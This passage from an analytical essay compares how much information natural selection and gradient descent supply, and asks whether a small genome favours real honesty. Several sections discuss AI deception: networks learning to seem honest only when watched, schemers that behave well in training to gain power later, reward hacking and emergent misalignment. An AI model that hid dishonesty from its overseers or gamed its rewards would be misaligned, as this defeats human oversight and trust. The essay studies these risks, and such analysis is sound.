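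A network can still store much less than its training data contains. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of storage for about every 520 tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised it until they were full, then began to replace memorised details with general patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Storage therefore limits gradient descent too, though far less than it limits natural selection.

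### The case for about one bit per generation

Yudkowsky and Soares cite mathematical bounds in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to support their figure of a "handful" of bits per generation. Their only source is *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams. According to a summary on LessWrong, Williams argued that most species had long ago reached the limit of the information that selection can maintain, and that there was no reason to think mammals more complex than dinosaurs. That argument concerns the total information in the genome, so it supports a limit on storage better than a limit on how much selection can add per generation.

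In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) estimated how fast selection adds information to the genome. He measured information by how unlikely an outcome would be without selection. If an allele makes up one in eight copies of a gene, drift alone gives it a one-in-eight chance of taking over the population. Selection that makes this outcome certain supplies three bits, because 2³ is 8. Kimura showed that the rate is proportional to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better allele replaces a worse one. With a load of 0.199, which he derived from theory, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at around 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

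Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to the original paper. Under this limit, if each mating pair has N offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. The limit is one bit if a pair has four offspring, two of which survive to replace their parents, and three bits if it has sixteen.

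Worden counts only information that shows in the animals' bodies and behaviour. A species gains one bit when an even mixture of blue and brown eyes becomes all blue, or when the spread of body weights halves. All traits share the gain, so Worden estimates that the brain gets less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, the last two million years of human evolution contain 80,000 generations, so the brain's design could have gained less than 10 kilobytes in that time.

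Worden concedes that the 1995 proof wasn't rigorous. Both derivations also treat selection as deterministic, ignoring drift, and this assumption matters a great deal.

### How recombination could raise the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model that allows much faster gains. In the model, each animal's genome has G sites, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

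Suppose G is 10,000 and the sites start at random. The average animal has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 5,040. If the animals reproduce by cloning, descendants of the best few soon take over, the differences between animals disappear, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found a gain of up to roughly one bit per generation without recombination. With recombination, each child mixes the sites of two parents, which restores the differences, and selection can make a similar gain again. If the mixing is thorough, nearly every site becomes good in about 200 generations. The population then gains an average of about 50 bits per generation, although only half the young die each time.

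The gain grows with the square root of the genome size, G. Worden calculates that for humans, with a genome of 100 million bits, it would be up to 10,000 bits per generation. He rejects this result because the model assumes that the effects of different sites on fitness add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness should at least be a product of the genes' effects rather than a sum.

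Having the effects of genes multiply instead of add is not enough to restore Worden's lower limit. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ranking animals by a product of separate effects gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, and in MacKay's model only rank decides who survives. The objection is stronger where a gene helps only alongside particular others, as with the parts of an eye. MacKay's model also starts with good versions of half the sites, while in nature good mutations are rare and chance eliminates most of them. Cohen, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found a large speed-up in a different model, of bacteria that take up genes from their surroundings, but that model also adds up the effects of genes.

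Recombination also invalidates a calculation by Yudkowsky. In a 2007 blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he reasoned that each harmful mutation eventually takes one death to remove, and that about one DNA base in 100 million mutates per generation. If selection provides one bit per generation, he argued, it can maintain only about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He later added a note to the post saying that his own simulation of a sexual population had not shown this limit. According to the LessWrong summary, his mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Animals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several. In his note, Yudkowsky advised readers to cite Williams's arguments instead of his calculation, and the 2025 supplement does so.

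Watkins, in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, calculates the most information selection can maintain by imagining a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding flies. A friend outside catches one fly and reads its genome, and the limit is the longest message that gets through. With recombination, this limit is of the order of 1/u², where u is the mutation rate per site. Without recombination, it is at most of the order of log(N)/u, where N is the population size. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, 1/u² is far more than the human genome could hold.

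Watkins assumes, like MacKay, that genetic effects add up and that the fitter half survives. He also assumes that each site in a child's genome can come from a different parent, and his result requires a population larger than 1/(4u), or 25 million at this mutation rate. The population of human ancestors was probably far smaller. His calculation removes the mathematical case for a 25-megabyte ceiling, but it doesn't show that our genome holds more than that.

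### A limit that allows for chance

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on additive effects or on any particular amount of recombination. They define information as the difference, in bits, between what evolution would probably produce with selection and what it would probably produce without it. Their bound on the gain in one generation is

ΔD ≤ kNC

where N is the population size and C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies among the animals. The factor k is 2 when selection acts on both parents and 1 in species that clone themselves.

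N appears because each animal in the next generation needs a new draw of parents, and selection can bias each draw slightly. When selection on one gene is strong, the draws mostly repeat each other, and a population gains as little as one bit per unit of C. When selection is weak, the population can gain up to N bits per unit. Kimura and Worden got much stricter limits because their deterministic calculations describe strong selection.

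In a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, selection on each gene was so weak that drift largely determined which version was common at any moment. Each gene stored only 0.09 bits of information, but together the genes stored 88 bits and shifted the trait they influenced far from where drift alone would have left it. Drift still dominates very small advantages at a single gene, as described in the previous section, but selection can store information in the average of many genes.

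With an effective population of 10,000, a k of 2 and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues point out that a million generations at this rate would add 75 megabytes, a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and therefore wasteful, and selection may have changed direction and undone earlier gains.

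So the handful of bits is a reasonable guess about what selection achieved, but population genetics does not prove it. The better evidence in Yudkowsky's 2007 note is that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. At 600 bits per generation, the last 80,000 human generations would have added 6 megabytes for the whole body, while Worden's figure for the brain is 10 kilobytes. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, or lower.

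### Pretraining

Gradient descent gets much more information per step in pretraining, because every token of text has a correct answer. Llama 3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so each answer could carry up to 17 bits. A trained model already predicts most of what comes next, which reduces the information per token to a few bits or less.

The billions or trillions of slopes that Yudkowsky and Soares point to overstate how much the network can learn from a batch. The slopes are calculated from the batch and the current parameters, so they can't contain more new information about the world than the batch does. If a batch has a million tokens and each carries two bits, the network can learn at most two million bits from it, however many parameters it has.

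The network keeps even less. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. If the finished model holds 3.6 bits per parameter, it has kept about 0.1 bits per token, or roughly 100,000 bits from each million-token batch. That is still more than 150 times the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' hypothetical case. So in pretraining, even on assumptions that favour selection, gradient descent learns more from a thousand batches than selection does in a thousand generations, as the supplement claims.

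### Reinforcement learning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a model gets less information from one reward for a whole answer than from supervised learning, which includes pretraining. Supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in an episode, while policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family that includes GRPO, provides a roughly fixed amount, on the order of one bit, however long the answer is. A model given a pass-or-fail mark on a 5,000-token solution learns only whether the solution was right.

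Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the correction to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights consists of one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 correction has about 3 million parameters, which should be ample to store that much information, and the model learned as well with it as with full training.

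In supervised learning on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank corrections fell behind as training went on, apparently because they had no capacity left. This difference supports the argument but doesn't measure the information directly. A small correction might also be enough because the pretrained model needed only a small change.

The same arithmetic applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. At one bit per answer, that makes at most 512 bits per step and 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, in total. This limit for a step of reinforcement learning is close to the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' bound would allow a human-sized population in one generation.

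A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit per answer only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, collects several researchers' reactions to the one-bit argument. Rishabh Agarwal points out that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a one-in-ten success. The rarer success does carry more information, about 20 bits against 3.3, but the model needs a million attempts, on average, to get one, so the average per attempt is only about 0.00002 bits. Susan Zhang raises a stronger objection to the general claim. She notes that the limit comes from rewarding only the finished answer, and that rewards for intermediate steps could supply information in proportion to the answer's length.

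*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, another blog post, tests this gap with a toy task in which models memorise a random number between 1 and N. A supervised learner is shown the number and needs only a few episodes, however large N is, whereas a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The post reports that 60 training runs confirmed this prediction.

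Yet reinforcement learning on language models often works fast. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. The post offers the speculative explanation that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any given task, while every bit of reward is about success at the task. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning beats repeated supervised training on the model's own successful answers, even though the supervised method gets a target at every token.

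On this explanation, the bit count really is low, and that limits what the reward can teach. A few well-aimed bits can improve a skill that a pretrained model nearly has, but they can't teach a model language from scratch. Older game-playing systems, which learned from rewards alone, needed enormous amounts of play. The post also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the designers want. If it doesn't, the same bits will train the model just as effectively to do the wrong thing.

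Natural selection's few bits all concern reproduction, so they are concentrated in the same way. The scarcity of reward information may also help explain why evolution strategies roughly matched GRPO in the experiments described earlier. Both methods learned from only a limited number of scores at each step, and although backpropagation can make better use of a score, it can't add information to it.

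Gradient descent therefore receives a lot of information in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but when it learns from one reward per answer, it receives information at a rate close to natural selection's. Human feedback starts with no more information than that, because a person who picks the better of two responses supplies at most one bit. The network's storage capacity stays large throughout training, so reinforcement learning makes small, targeted changes to a network that pretraining has already filled. Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between gradient descent and natural selection is strongest for pretraining and much weaker for the stage when developers reward a model for its behaviour.

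## Whether a small genome favours simpler goals

A shortage of room in the genome could affect which goals an animal ends up with, as well as how much it inherits. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about friendship, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends on such an effect. In steps, it runs:

1. A genome has little room, so natural selection favours traits that take few instructions to build.
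2. Human ancestors did better when others saw them as honest and friendly.
3. Genes that build a real friend take up less room than complete instructions for faking friendship.
4. Gradient descent has room for the instructions.
5. So a network can learn to seem honest and friendly without being either.

Step 3 is the least obvious. In his chatroom conversation with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky explained that our ancestors already predicted other people by running their own brains in a pretend mode. A few extra circuits would make a brain feel some of what it imagines the other person feeling, so that you wince when somebody else drops a rock on their foot. People with such brains do favours and build up goodwill. Caring about others therefore takes little extra genetic information, but only because the ability to imagine another mind, which takes much more, was there already. The supplement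 adds that our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

On step 4, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but they think natural selection favours them much more strongly.

### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing"

Alexander had given the example of a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most children learn at least some of the first rule, while a few, such as sociopaths, learn only the second. Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't learn the first rule too.

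Yudkowsky answered that children respond to punishment using inborn equipment that an AI lacks. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, but a species without that inborn response won't grow one when put in the cold. Growing the coat only in the cold takes more inborn instructions than always growing it, because the animal needs a cold sensor and a link from the sensor to the fur. By the same measure, "don't steal" is simpler than "don't steal if someone might catch you", which adds a condition and requires the ability to judge the risk.

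But the coat also shows that genomes encode conditional rules when those rules improve fitness enough. Yudkowsky grants that humans arguably have an imperfect "unless I get caught" rule, seen when children test what they can get away with.

Alexander offered another explanation that doesn't require special genes. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught", misjudges the risk, and gets caught even when the theft seemed safe. The child settles on "never steal" and doesn't test that rule again. On this account, an AI might become honest in the same way if it was punished before it could judge when it was being watched. Yudkowsky rejected the idea. He pointed out that people solve a logic puzzle better when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, and that the Soviet Union failed to raise a new kind of human by training children.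 Both points suggest that humans have inborn social instincts, but they don't show that "don't steal" won because the genome is small.

### What "simple" measures in each case

A search process has a simplicity bias if it finds solutions with short descriptions more often than others that fit equally well. In his reply to the Bankless interview, Quintin Pope wrote that gradient descent already has a strong simplicity bias, and that he saw no particular reason to expect natural selection's to differ if both trained the same network. Whitelam and colleagues found that small mutations and selection follow the gradient on average, which supports his view. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) also supports it, reporting that a simple class of evolutionary algorithms, built on a model from population genetics, approximates gradient descent on a handwritten digit recognition task.

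Pope also objects that, in the human case, selection searched for a learning process, whereas gradient descent searches for a trained mind. A short description of one therefore can't be compared with a short description of the other.

For a genome, the description length of a trait is the amount of DNA that development needs to produce it. For a network, researchers measure the simplicity of the functions it can compute. A function f is the complete list of answers to a set of inputs, and researchers call it simple if that list can be compressed into a short description. They define P(f) as the probability that a network with random parameters computes f. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses another measure, parameter simplicity, which is high when a network uses few parameters for an algorithm. Such an algorithm leaves more parameters for other work that increases reward, so there is some reason to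 expect training to favour it even in a large network.

These measures give different results in the stealing example. A gene that makes people share the feelings they imagine in others may be short. An adult who grew up with that gene has views on taking a pen from work, copying a film and keeping a lost wallet, and a full description of those views would be much longer than the gene. The bottleneck limits the genome but not the complexity that experience adds to the adult mind. So Pope is right that a small genome does not imply a simple mind. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that the small genome had no room for a guide to lying, but they can't infer from its size that an adult human's goals are simpler than a network's would be.

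Within a single network, the effect of a simplicity bias depends on the training data. Suppose adding "unless nobody will find out" to the rule "don't steal" takes 20 extra bits, and each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a rule. Training would then find the plain rule about a million times (2²⁰) as often. This applies only while both rules fit the training data equally well, as they do if every theft in training is caught and punished. If some thefts go unnoticed and earn a reward, the plain rule fits worse, and a network with billions of parameters easily has room for 20 more bits. The clause also takes fewer bits if the network already represents whether anyone is watching, as a language model trained on thousands of detective stories probably does.

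The bottleneck therefore matters most when training rewards dishonesty, because that is when spare capacity lets a network learn the exception. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist argues that natural selection scored only the spread of genes and left simplicity to determine the rest, while AI developers can supply the right answer in billions of cases and so leave much less undetermined. The pessimist replies that developers then apply reinforcement learning. This reply has some merit, since a single reward for a whole answer carries at most about one bit of information.

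### Simplicity without a shortage of room

There is good evidence that evolution favours simple structures, at least in molecules. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, analysed 34,287 protein complexes (clusters of proteins that stick together). They measured a cluster's complexity by the smallest number of different sticky surfaces needed to assemble it. The common six-protein clusters were simple and highly symmetric.

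To find out why, they simulated the evolution of flat shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. Every 16-tile shape had the same, maximum fitness, so selection could not favour one over another. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

Johnston and colleagues explain the result with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that types at random on a keyboard with M keys has a chance of 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times has a chance of 1/M²¹. Mutation alters instructions for growing a structure, and more sets of instructions lead to a simple structure than to a complicated one. In general, the probability P(p) of getting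 structure p from a random genome obeys

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) approximates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants for the system. The same pattern held for natural RNA molecules. For those 30 bases long, about 3 million folded shapes are possible, but a database of natural ones contained only 17,603, mostly simple. How often random sequences folded into a shape predicted how often it occurred in nature, with a correlation of 0.71.

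This supports the conclusion of step 1 but not the reason given for it. The simulated genomes were large enough to encode all 13 million shapes, yet simple shapes still predominated. The bound requires many more genomes than structures, so that many genomes produce the same structure. Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy, and Johnston and colleagues cite them as a parallel case. This kind of simplicity bias is no reason to expect natural selection and gradient descent to differ sharply.

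A protein cluster is also very different from a goal, and nobody has measured the description length of a drive such as friendship. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the protein finding to biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simplified model of how bodies develop, but warns that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get.

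### Random guessing and gradient descent

Researchers have tested whether gradient descent adds a simplicity bias of its own by comparing it with drawing random parameters until a network fits the training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that training finds a given function about as often as random sampling would, which suggested that gradient descent adds little. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this at a larger scale. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function came up, defining a function by its answers to the test questions. The probabilities of these functions under random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the most probable ones,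 which were simple and made few errors. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the design of the network. However, they estimated the random-sampling probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, guessed the weights, using few training examples, and got test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. In Peleg and Hein's experiments (2024), guessing did worse than gradient descent, and they traced the earlier result to how Chiang et al. had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved for a simplified kind of network that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

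Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained much of the disagreement. Guessing is too slow with more than a few dozen examples, so they used a method from physics that estimates how many parameter settings give each level of accuracy. Their networks sorted images of digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. Every weight was either +1 or −1, and the smallest network had about 76,000 weights. The table gives that network's accuracy on new images, in per cent.

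| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothes, though a deeper network's gap on digits widened again between 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent does seem to contribute something, since it made the solutions in these experiments better than typical ones. Accuracy on new images is only indirect evidence of simplicity, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent ends up with a wide assortment of special cases.

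A theorem from October 2026 shows how much of the work the network's design can do alone. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D, and choose its parameters at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, the large one's error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most of the order of

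wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the width W roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles this bound. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so random choice usually lands on something equivalent to it.

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary falsify m of the n training labels. The large network has to fit the false labels too, yet the bound rises only to the order of W(wD + m)d / n, so a few false labels do limited damage to its predictions on other inputs. Their proof builds a network that follows the true rule except in narrow spikes at the falsely labelled inputs, though they neither assume nor expect that the randomly chosen network works this way. The result partly supports and partly weakens the honesty argument, because a large network can learn a general rule despite some bad examples but can also learn exceptions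 to it.

Language models provide a more direct comparison between a general rule and a conditional one. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on many unrelated questions, although the model has ample capacity to confine the bad behaviour to the subject it was trained on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for such a confined solution by trying several learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that matched the training loss and behaved better elsewhere. Gradient descent produced a broad trait even though the model had room for a narrow one, which counts against step 5 as a general expectation. The result is not reassuring, however, because the broad trait was a bad one and spread unevenly across questions.

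### A simulated genome

The experiments closest to the argument put a genome-like bottleneck into a neural network. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. The small network receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It has too few parameters to store every connection, so it has to learn wiring rules. The researchers trained the brain for a while, trained the genome to reproduce the brain's connections, built a new brain from the genome, and repeated the cycle.

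The genome could specify a brain of 636,010 parameters using only 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any training of its own, that brain recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained one. At 1,038-fold compression, the untrained brain recognised 79 per cent.

An experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded for moving forward quickly, bears on honesty. Without compression, the animal often learned to tumble on its head or glide on its back. With a genome that compressed its brain by a factor of 4.9, it ran normally from the first episode. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed version also adapted faster, because it had no tumbling or gliding to unlearn.

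Shuvaev and colleagues trained both genome and brain by gradient descent, so the bottleneck, rather than the search method, probably made the tricks disappear. This supports steps 1 and 3, and it means engineers could try adding a bottleneck without giving up gradient descent. But running may compress well because it repeats one movement, and honesty might not have the same advantage over lying. Compression also did not always extract something general, since a genome trained on digits slightly slowed a brain that then had to learn items of clothing. And in the experiments described earlier, evolution strategies avoided one kind of reward hacking without a genome.

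*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed part of this on memory tasks. A small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, generated the connections between modules of a larger one. These connections were much the same from module to module, whereas directly trained connections were uncorrelated. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better than directly trained ones. A bottleneck thus tends to produce regular, robust structure, but these tasks did not test whether it removes tricks.

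### Many drives and many dishonest species

Humans have hunger, lust, curiosity, pride and many other drives, rather than a single goal such as "spread your genes". This suggests that a narrow bottleneck doesn't favour simple goals in the everyday sense. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a mutation can more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it want to spread its genes and also know that rotten food will hinder this. Each drive takes only a small change to what is already there, so a small genome can accumulate many of them. A bottleneck that works like this would do little to help an engineer who wanted a system with one simple goal.

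A simple goal is not necessarily a good one. *Scheming AIs* asks whether a preference for simplicity would favour schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The goal "gain power" is also short, and a system capable enough to work out that good behaviour serves it would not need separate instructions for each situation.

Other animals also pose a problem for the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most evolved organisms are unlike humans in honesty and friendship. Male lions, and males of some primate species, routinely kill the young of other males so that they can have more of their own. A lion's genome is about as small as ours, so the bottleneck cannot by itself explain why humans turned out differently. Yudkowsky's own account relies heavily on social conditions: repeated dealings, imperfect reputations, and a contest between deceivers and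 those trying to detect them that neither side quite won. According to the supplement, even a second run of evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results.

The argument supports only a narrower claim, that where looking honest was an advantage, a small genome may have made real honesty the simpler way to look honest. Even then, a small genome did not reliably produce honesty, since the people in Alexander's example who learn only "don't get caught stealing" have genomes the same size as everyone else's.

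## Selecting a genome that builds a learning brain

Natural selection can change an animal's values only by changing its genes, and genes affect those values through a chain of steps:

1. Genes set up the brain's learning rules, which determine how experience changes the connections between nerve cells. They also set up its reward circuitry, the inborn parts that mark some experiences as good or bad.
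2. Experience alters the connections, and the animal comes to seek what it has found rewarding.
3. The animal acts on these learned goals, and its actions affect how many copies of its genes it leaves.

An adult animal's values can be written as v = L(g, e), where g is its genome, e is its experience, and L is the whole process of growth and learning. Selection favours genomes that produced values that worked well in past surroundings. If e changes, v can change within one generation while g stays the same, before selection can correct the result.

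What an animal learns does not enter its genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, and that all they learned is lost when they die. Only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits remains. Human parents can teach their children, but each child still has to learn the lesson afresh.

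### Three levels, and a liking for ice cream

Pope divides any learning system, human or artificial, into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between nerve cells) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies the stored material to the present situation | Momentary activity of nerve cells | Momentary activity of the network |

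Training code specifies how a network's layers connect, how to calculate the loss and how to update the weights. The genome does much the same for the brain. Pope acknowledges that the genome also wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, but thinks people learn most of what the middle level contains, including their values.

Yudkowsky often uses ice cream to make the same point as the sucralose example, since it combines more sugar, fat and salt than the honey, strawberries and cooked gazelle that humans evolved to want. Pope explains the liking for ice cream level by level. At the top level, genes for reward circuitry that responds to food rich in sugar, fat and salt spread because ancestors who ate such food tended to leave more offspring. At the bottom level, that circuitry fires when somebody today tastes ice cream. The learning rules then change the middle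 level by strengthening the connections that led to the eating, and the person starts to walk home past the ice cream shop.

On this account, the person likes ice cream because eating it was rewarding, not because a stored desire for gazelle misfired in a new setting. Pope concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, and grants that this is not easy, since they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. One reader replied that the ice cream case is then an example of a badly chosen reward, and that developers will make the same mistake because a simple reward is easier to set up than a correct one. The reply has some force, because sweetness was a good thing to reward until people could manufacture it cheaply.

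### Why no ancestor could want genetic fitness

Pope also argues that selection could not have made humans want genetic fitness itself. In his view, people form values around concepts they already have. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so somebody who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it. No ancestral human had the concept, so they didn't differ in how much they valued fitness, and selection had no variation to act on.

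The Price equation gives the same result. Let z measure how much an individual values genetic fitness. If z is zero for everyone, its covariance with fitness, Cov(w, z), is zero too. A mutation could supply some variation, but a gene that made people value fitness once somebody explained it would have no advantage in a population where nobody could explain it. William Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964, only two or three human generations ago.

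Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, but that can't by itself explain why people who could afford eight children often choose two (whether this makes humans misaligned is a separate dispute). They knew about children, siblings and grandchildren, and some presumably wanted children more than others did. Selection could act on that variation, and a strong wish for many surviving descendants would have come close to a wish for fitness. Selection probably didn't produce such a wish because, before contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for babies had children anyway, so an extra wish for descendants added little.

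Hubinger and colleagues make a related argument from description length in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A goal takes few instructions to specify if the animal's senses supply most of the information about it, as they do for food and pain. Nothing early humans saw or felt revealed that DNA existed, so a genome that made them pursue genetic fitness would have had to include a model of DNA and of the many things that affect fitness.

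They add that such a goal would take a lot of computation to act on, even if the genome had room for it. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would avoid stubbing its toe without working that out.

Both arguments depend on the fact that ancestral experience contained no information about genes. A language model's training text describes human values at length, so neither argument shows that gradient descent cannot instil those values in the model.

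### What genes can target

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner extends the problem to far more ordinary concepts. An AI developer who wants a network to value trees can't write code in advance that finds the network's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where training will put it. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner, because each brain learns those concepts for itself and may store them in different places.

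Genes could connect a circuit to a concept such as "person" if brains reliably stored it in the same place relative to simpler concepts. Turner argues against this because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in their brains, yet they care about others too. Turner put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a discussion, and lowered it to 3 per cent in August 2022.

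However, genes can connect circuits to the senses, because the nerves from the eye arrive at a predictable place. Turner accepts that a genome could build a detector for cute faces. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, which fits the theory well.

Mates are harder, because choosing one involves a great deal of learning. But crude sensory cues can guide much of the choice, as the mistakes they cause show. In 1983 the zoologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass resembled a female. According to one reply to Turner, genes can also use signals from inside the body. Organisms regulated hunger and reproduction long before complex brains evolved, so genes could reward a bodily state and leave the brain to learn which people and situations lead to it.

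Status is the hardest of the three, and Turner specifically denies that the genome can detect whether you think someone ranks above you. Yet in a 2005 experiment, Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found that male rhesus macaques would give up fruit juice to look at the faces of high-ranking monkeys but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. A face alone doesn't reliably show a monkey's rank, so learned knowledge about individuals probably affected what the monkeys found rewarding.

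Steven Byrnes's account of the brain suggests how this could happen without a gene for detecting status. Byrnes separates the parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, from parts that the genome largely specifies, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inborn parts process sights and sounds crudely on their own. When they react to a threatening posture, for example, the reaction serves as a training signal, and predictors in the learning parts come to respond to whatever usually precedes it. The sight of a particular rival, or the mere thought of him, can then set off the predictor, without any gene having to specify where the brain stores its idea of that rival.

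Another reply to Turner makes a similar proposal, called "proxy matching". Its best-known example is imprinting. A young bird has an inborn preference for something roughly like a parent, and during a short period after hatching it learns to recognise whatever fits. The learned concept then guides the bird in place of the inborn preference. The method fails when the wrong thing is nearby, as when Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him.

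These cases are consistent with Turner's claim about the mechanism, since none of them requires a gene that locates a learned concept. But they show that genes can steer learning towards quite abstract targets. In a later comment, Turner observes that crude sensory rewards somehow leave people caring about real things such as dogs, food and family. This supports some optimism about AI, because it means a learner can come to value a target that its reward doesn't define exactly. No comparable set of cues identifies genetic fitness as a whole, as opposed to sex, food or babies.

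Another objection, from behaviour genetics, is that genetic differences partly explain why people's values differ. *The heritability of human values* raises it against shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how values form through learning. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome presumably contains no mathematics. Genes might affect how quickly some brain regions learn, for example. Heritability therefore shows that genes influence values, but not that they specify them.

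### Why selection would favour intermediate goals

Even an ancestor who understood reproduction might have done better with a taste for food than with a wish for descendants alone. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when this is true. In their model, an animal decides whether to eat. It will reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, but it has only rough estimates of both. Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal, and eating has a value y of its own. If δ is the animal's estimate of p − q, it eats when

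y + δ > 0

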